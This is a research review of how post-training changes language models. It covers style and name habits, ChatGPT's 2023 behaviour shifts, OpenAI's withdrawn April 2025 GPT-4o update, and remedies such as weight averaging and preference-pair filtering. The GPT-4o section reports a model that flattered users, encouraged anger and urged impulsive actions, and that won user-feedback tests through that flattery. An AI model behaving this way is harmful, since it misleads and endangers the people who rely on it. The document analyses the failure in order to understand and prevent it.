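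Formatting can change in opposite directions at different companies. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays. The base model produced 28 pieces of Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and the assistant produced five. Em dashes fell from four to none, while an OpenAI model used 14 per thousand words. The paper names RLHF as the deciding variable, but the Llama assistant had also been through SFT, and the paper tested no OpenAI base model. With only four dashes, the drop in Llama could also be chance. If both versions used dashes equally often, all four would still appear in the base model's essays about one time in 20.

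On balance, these results suggest that tuning moves a model's grammar away from human usage. Reinhart and colleagues' matched passages are much stronger evidence than an average of uneven ratios, and most of Mahapatra's pairs also show this shift. The effect of tuning on headings, dashes and stock phrases seems to vary by developer.

### Recognizable models and recurring names

Tuned models have individual styles as well as shared ones. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of their six models wrote a passage, or whether a human did. It was right 66 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same kind of model. It tended to mistake the smaller Llama assistant for the larger one rather than for its own base model, so tuning changed style more noticeably than a ninefold difference in size did.

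A model's style can persist even when it imitates someone else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the style of particular people, and each model's reviews formed their own cluster on a two-dimensional map. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The clusters also don't show whether pretraining or tuning created each style.

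Character names are an easy habit to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated stories with 20 models in four languages and calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a first name:

collision probability = Σ c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3 per cent, about what it would be if 14 names were used equally often. The most common names included Elara and Elias.

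Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced one such habit, recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Outsiders can trace a habit this way only when the developer publishes its data. Even then, post-training data can include both example answers and preference pairs, so finding the stories there doesn't by itself show that preference fine-tuning caused the habit.

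### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Companies also change models that people already use. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and the first version of the paper seemed to confirm it. GPT-4 had identified 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers as prime in March but only 2.4 per cent in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

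Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. When they gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite. On this account, GPT-4 had switched from one guess to the other. They argued that fine-tuning changes how a model behaves much more readily than what it can do, and that the paper that reported the test contained no evidence of lost capability.

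Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers to the test. The table shows some of the revised results. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. An integer is happy if repeatedly adding the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
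|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code that passes tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code without surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

GPT-4 still did worse on primes in June, when it called about 99 per cent of all the numbers composite. But its 84 per cent accuracy in March seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version nearly always guessed "prime". If that version again recognized 97.6 per cent of the primes, it must also have recognized about 70 per cent of the composites.

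The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95 per cent of those have a factor below 30. Two-thirds are even or end in 5, so a model could identify them by the last digit alone. The March version could apparently recognize easy composites but not hard ones.

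Its written working wasn't always a real primality test either. For 19,997, it listed the primes up to 139 and said that none of them divided the number, but it showed no divisions. For 4,323, it said that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder, although the result is exactly 1,441. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers, seven of which reached the correct conclusion, and judged the reasoning mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor considered such answers an imitation of the procedure, but acknowledged that the line between imitation and calculation is unclear.

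Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is less convincing about the importance of written reasoning. Every prompt in the main test asked the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so and wrote 638 characters on average. In June it usually wrote just "Yes" or "No", averaging four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but thought it made little difference, because the March version wasn't carrying out the test anyway. But on the mixed set of numbers, asking for steps had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent.

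Happy numbers are a clearer case because the answer is a count, not a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to reason, it was right 27 per cent of the time in March and 32 per cent in June. When they did ask, accuracy was 83.6 per cent in March but only 35.2 per cent in June, when the average answer had shrunk from about 2,160 characters to ten. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it lost accuracy because it had stopped writing out the steps, even when told to. It may still have been able to follow the procedure under a different prompt, but neither group established this.

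Formatting accounts for the apparent collapse in programming. Chen and colleagues submitted the models' solutions to 50 easy problems to an online judge, which accepts only valid code. The prompt asked for code alone, but in June the models surrounded it with marks that make it display neatly in a chat window. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In the revised version, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52 per cent in the earlier test to 70 per cent in June. The gain is uncertain because it amounts to only nine problems. But the June models did fail to follow the instruction, which could break any software that ran their code automatically.

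The largest change in the paper had a similar cause. When Chen and colleagues asked for "yes or no" in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent, largely because the June version wrote the word with a capital letter. Format could also make the newer model look better. On questions that required a search of Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. In the printed example, the March version found the right answer but gave it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

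Changes in answer length varied by model and task. GPT-4's refusals to answer sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, as it replaced explanations with a brief apology, but its code answers became 20 per cent longer. GPT-3.5's answers became about 22 per cent longer on questions about prime numbers and more than 60 per cent longer on questions about happy numbers.

GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion survey questions, down from 97.6 per cent in March to 22.1 per cent in June. When it declined, it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27 per cent of its choices changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, chance alone changed only 3 to 7 per cent of choices.

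These comparisons establish that the models changed, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it did between March and June. The changes could have come from more preference tuning, new SFT examples or separate safety training. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that abilities come from pretraining and so should stay much the same. That is reasonable to expect, but InstructGPT's losses on public tasks are a reason not to assume it. The tasks in these comparisons may also exaggerate how much ChatGPT was changing. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at regular intervals, and according to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5 per cent.

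For users, a change in a model's default behaviour can be as disruptive as a lost skill. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people spend a long time finding prompts that work, and that an update can make those prompts useless. OpenAI let developers keep using a dated snapshot of the model, but only for a few months.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

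OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, describes the training. OpenAI first used SFT, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

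Giving user feedback more weight in training can favour flattering answers over frank ones. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1. If feedback has 20 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.80 to 0.68. If feedback has 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.60. OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights it used.

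Three kinds of check before release gave conflicting indications:

| Check | What it indicated | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed datasets | Results were generally good, including on behaviour | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measurements lacked enough detail on sycophancy |
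| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy wasn't an explicit subject of the trials, and some testers worried more about tone and style |

OpenAI released an update with good scores despite a few testers' unfavourable impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained the model to win. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would be expected to do well on it.

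By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, and it says this reduced much of the harm. The effect suggests that much of the flattery was a default that a prompt could moderate. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

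OpenAI's accounts are much better evidence about cause than outsiders could have gathered, because OpenAI knew what it had changed. The evidence is still incomplete, since OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and neither account reports a training run with only the new reward removed. The case also doesn't show that ordinary comparisons would have had the same effect, because in standard RLHF people compare several answers, whereas a thumbs-up is a rating of a single one.

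OpenAI promised several changes to its release process. It would treat behavioural problems, including those with hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on trials more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and user tests. For some updates, volunteers would try the model in an "alpha" phase before its general release. OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so it also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

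## Experiments in preventing or reversing the changes

After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI restored the previous version, which also discarded any improvements from the update. Researchers have tried to keep more of tuning's benefits by changing the weights, the training data, the size of the training steps or the prompt. These experiments also test explanations for the losses, because if changing one thing alone prevents a loss, that thing was part of the cause.

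### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. After SFT, the researchers trained the model to be helpful and harmless by rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. They measured losses in ability relative to the SFT model, so the results cover only the preference stage.

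As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues show these scores only in plots, but the losses were clearly uneven. The translation axis runs from 5 to 30 BLEU points, while the common-sense axis covers less than 2 percentage points.

The remedy that worked best needs no further training. It averages each weight in the network before and after RLHF:

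θ_avg = (1 − α) θ_SFT + α θ_RLHF

Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the model's weights from their SFT values to their RLHF values. If a weight was 0.50 after SFT and 0.60 after RLHF, α = 0.2 gives 0.52. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run.

Averaging is useful only if it reduces the losses in benchmark scores by a larger fraction than it reduces the gain in reward. Lin and colleagues compared it with stopping training early, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights, and training the model to match the SFT model's outputs. All of these methods reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, averaging kept higher benchmark scores than nearly every alternative. It also did much better than a stronger KL penalty in PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF.

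Mixing in pretraining text, which had recovered several of InstructGPT's scores, gave better results than averaging for reading comprehension but worse results for common sense and translation. The largest mix included 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, four times the 400 million tokens of alignment data. This is about 0.13 per cent of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens (the paper's figure is 0.03 per cent), so it may have contained little text relevant to some skills.

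The success of averaging shows that the model could have gained much of the reward while losing less skill. But it doesn't show whether the RLHF model still had its old skills, because averaging partly restores the weights that held them.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the losses without lowering the reward. By their formula, the result is 80 per cent SFT model, so it is surprising that the reward doesn't fall. In one of their graphs, ratios from 0.2 to 0.4 all give rewards near the top of the range, which would make sense if α were the SFT model's share instead. Anyone using α = 0.2 would need to check which model gets the larger weight.

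### Averaging by layer

OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 layers. Lin and colleagues averaged the model's weights from before and after RLHF in the first eight layers and kept the post-RLHF weights in the rest. This improved both reading comprehension and reward. The same happened in models trained with DPO and PPO.

Their explanation is that early layers represent basic features, such as the meanings of words, that help with chat and older tasks alike. The SFT and RLHF versions may have learned partly different features, so their average has more to draw on. They prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Two models each use n features, n₀ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. If the two tasks have the same set of labels, accuracy rises with

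(1 − p)√n for one model alone, and √2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n₀) for the average.

With no shared features, the second quantity is √2 times the first. With complete overlap the two are equal, and averaging doesn't help, nor does it help if the tasks have no labels in common. The classifier has a single layer and the language model has 26, so the proof supports the explanation only by analogy. Another possibility is that RLHF changed the early layers in ways that weren't needed to increase the reward.

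Lin and colleagues then gave each third of the network its own ratio, a method they call heterogeneous model averaging (the 2023 version of *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* calls it adaptive model averaging). They held the mean of the three ratios fixed and chose the combination that made about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model most probable. This gave a better trade-off than a single ratio. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the extra ratios fitted the reward too closely. When the researchers instead chose a ratio for every layer to protect reading comprehension, using data for that skill, the model did poorly on common sense.

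They also applied the method to two released models of about seven billion parameters. Zephyr-7B-β was trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is based on Google's Gemma 7B. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates were calculated from GPT-4's judgments.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged by layer | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
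| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores improved, but none by more than 1.5 points. Zephyr-7B-β's higher win rate amounts to about ten of the 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. The comparison also omits the SFT models' scores, so it doesn't show how much DPO had lowered the scores or how much of that loss averaging recovered. In CapTrack's merging tests, reducing forgetting always meant losing some of the benefit of SFT, so averaging may not generally work without a similar tradeoff.

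### Filtering the preference pairs

Some preference pairs may do more damage than others. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* presents BALIGN, a method that gives each pair a risk score before DPO and keeps only the pairs with the lowest scores. The score has three parts:

- **Reference margin:** the chosen answer's average log-probability per token under the starting model, minus the rejected answer's. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the chosen answer and has little to learn. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong preference. Both raise the risk score.
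- **Length difference:** the gap between the two answers in tokens, in either direction.
- **Similarity to general text:** how far the prompt and chosen answer share vocabulary with text from general benchmarks, with rare words counting for more.

BALIGN scales each part to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with an adjustable weight on similarity.

To test the parts separately, the researchers sorted the HH dialogues by each part in turn, divided them into five equal groups, and ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each group. The table shows the average loss over five benchmarks (MMLU, IFEval, GSM8K, HumanEval and the science exam ARC-Challenge). The last column shows the gain in preference accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

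| Risk group | Points lost, sorted by margin | Points lost, sorted by length | Points lost, sorted by similarity | Preference gain, sorted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

The groups were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. Training on the pairs with the most extreme margins lowered the model's score by 3.5 points, while training on those with the smallest margins barely lowered it. This is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, though some other property that varies with the margin may be responsible. For example, averages over a few tokens vary more than averages over many, so the extreme group may contain many short answers.

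Forgetting didn't rise with the pairs' similarity to general text, a result that fits the researchers' theory less well. They argue that similar pairs interfere with the weights behind general skills, which should cause more forgetting. The model did learn less about preferences from those pairs.

In the main experiment, BALIGN kept 5 per cent of the pairs. Each cell shows the change in the benchmark average, then the change in preference accuracy.

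| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | −5.4, +3.8 | −2.1, +3.2 | −0.9, +4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | −5.4, +8.7 | −1.1, +7.0 | −0.9, +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | −2.3, +3.3 | −1.1, +1.9 | −0.4, +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | −1.5, +8.1 | −0.7, +3.5 | −0.1, +8.4 |

Filtering had the clearest protective effect on arithmetic and instruction following. On the helpfulness data, training on all pairs cut Llama's GSM8K score from 84.9 to 76.3 and its IFEval score from 80.6 to 70.7. With BALIGN filtering, Llama scored 85.6 on GSM8K and 78.5 on IFEval.

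However, training on a random 5 per cent of the pairs already avoided between half and four-fifths of the loss. That cuts a run from about 1,000 training steps to about 50, so much of the protection probably came from training less. BALIGN's further advantage over random selection sometimes depends on a few test problems. For Llama on the helpfulness data, nearly all of it came from HumanEval, where the BALIGN model solved nine more of the 164 programming problems than the model trained on random pairs.

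Careful selection had a clearer effect on what the models learned about preferences. On the harmlessness data, Llama lost about as much with random pairs as with BALIGN's, but its preference accuracy rose by 7 points with random pairs and by nearly 11 with BALIGN's. Preference accuracy measures how well a model ranks existing answers, so these gains don't necessarily mean that the model writes better ones.

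### Smaller training steps

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model for a specialized field, a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general skills and gives about the same performance in that field as a larger one. If so, some of the forgetting that researchers have blamed on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came from unnecessarily large steps.

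A lower learning rate didn't always prevent the loss of capabilities, so the researchers also tested averaging, LoRA, a penalty on changes to the weights, and a new method that reweights the training loss token by token. The new method gave the best balance, ahead of averaging, but none of the methods eliminated the trade-off. When Chen and colleagues trained models on the models' own correct answers, lowering the learning rate reduced the gain as well as the forgetting.

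Both results concern SFT. The DPO experiments above don't test whether the same is true of DPO, though it is reasonable to expect something similar, since smaller steps would also tend to leave the model closer to its start. Lin and colleagues tried three learning rates for DPO and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out preferences, but didn't compare how much each made the model forget. The BALIGN experiments used a single rate. A proper test would run DPO at several rates and compare forgetting between models that had learned the preferences equally well. Otherwise, a model trained at a low rate could forget less only because it had learned less.

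### Protecting variety with annotations

None of these experiments measured whether a model's answers became more alike. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) focus on this loss of variety in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* and trace it to the narrow range of subjects in tuning data. Their experiments use supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning.

The researchers measure variety by having a model write many stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another language model labels each story on eight attributes, such as its location, its genre and the main character's name. They then calculate the entropy of the labels for each attribute and average the results.

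A controlled test supports their explanation. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The sets were the same size, so the difference came from the range of topics in the data.

Springer and colleagues therefore separate the choice of subject from the writing:

P(y|x) = Σ_z R(z|x) Q(y|x, z)

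Here z is a subject, such as a story set in Baghdad, R is the probability of choosing it, and Q is the probability of a particular text once the model has chosen. Ordinary SFT changes both R and Q. Their method tries to change only Q, in three steps:

1. **Pretraining:** a language model adds tags for topic, location, people and so on before each passage of the pretraining text. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
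2. **SFT:** the example answers get tags too, but the training loss ignores them. The model learns how to write an answer that fits its tags without direct training on which tags to choose.
3. **Use:** the model writes tags first and then an answer that follows them. The user sees only the answer.

The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch. The table shows the entropy of their stories.

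| | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| With the annotation method | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
| Share of the lost entropy recovered | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The paper's headline claim of a sixfold reduction in collapse applies only to the largest model, where the loss was 1.68 with ordinary SFT and 0.26 with annotations. At one billion parameters, the reduction was only about twofold. The results are too irregular to establish that the method works better as models grow.

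Accuracy hardly suffered. At every model size, average scores on nine knowledge and reasoning tests were within 1.4 points of those after ordinary SFT, and GSM8K scores were within one point. The effect on writing quality is less clear. In one story printed in the paper, a young woman called Amira meets a shadowy figure, but the next sentence names the pair as Mir Hussein and Abbey.

The main drawback is that the method has to begin in pretraining, so developers can't simply apply it to an existing model. When the researchers used tags only during SFT, the one-billion-parameter model's entropy was 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. Developers also have to pay for a language model to annotate the pretraining text.

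### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can recover some variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues, who attributed part of the narrowing to raters' taste for familiar text, proposed verbalized sampling. A user asks for five jokes instead of one, each with a probability, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that a model gives its most typical joke when asked for only one, but something closer to the range it learned in pretraining when asked for a set with probabilities.

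Springer and colleagues tested a similar prompt, which asked for several different stories in one reply but not for their probabilities, on released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt raised the entropy, but every assistant's entropy remained well below its base model's. With ordinary prompts, the gap grew with model size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger assistants wrote less varied ones. The assistants' training had included more than SFT, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the gap.

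Prompting can restore some of the variety lost in tuning without changing the weights, so the tuned model must still be able to produce it. In the annotation experiment, the same 2.5-billion-parameter model had an entropy of 8.30 when it wrote tags first and 7.01 when it didn't. Low variety in a model's default output is therefore a poor guide to how much variety it can produce, at least if its pretraining taught it to use tags.

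A model can give more varied answers without recovering the base model's range. When it writes five stories in one reply, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. West and Potts found that tuned models avoided repeats in this way when generating random numbers, which made the sequences look more even but less random. A fairer test would compare the pooled answers with the base model's to see whether the same subjects appear in similar proportions.

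The remaining gap may exist because training erased some of the base model's range, or because a better prompt is needed to recover it. Some of the missing range was also rambling and not worth recovering. On mathematics problems, turning off the Olmo 3 model's written reasoning restored no variety, but that was only one way of changing how a model answers. Failing to recover variety with prompts doesn't prove that training erased it. The annotation method doesn't settle the question either, because it prevents the loss instead of reversing it.

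The table compares these remedies with two others, InstructGPT's pretraining mix and the length corrections for DPO.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | Reading comprehension, translation and, slightly, common sense | Some reward in many settings | RLHF and DPO, 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| Pretraining text during RLHF | Many public-task scores | Twice the training time, and access to the text | InstructGPT, up to 175 billion |
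| Filtering pairs with BALIGN | Arithmetic, instruction following and other general skills | Scoring every pair with the starting model | DPO on assistants, 7 and 8 billion |
| Smaller learning rate | General skills | Sometimes part of the gain | SFT, mostly for special fields |
| Length corrections in DPO | Answer length | A modified loss, usually with a setting to tune | DPO, 2.8 to 72 billion |
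| Annotations | Variety of subjects | Annotated pretraining from the start | SFT, 0.6 to 2.5 billion |
| Several answers in one reply | Part of the variety of subjects | Longer replies | Released assistants, 0.5 to 72 billion |
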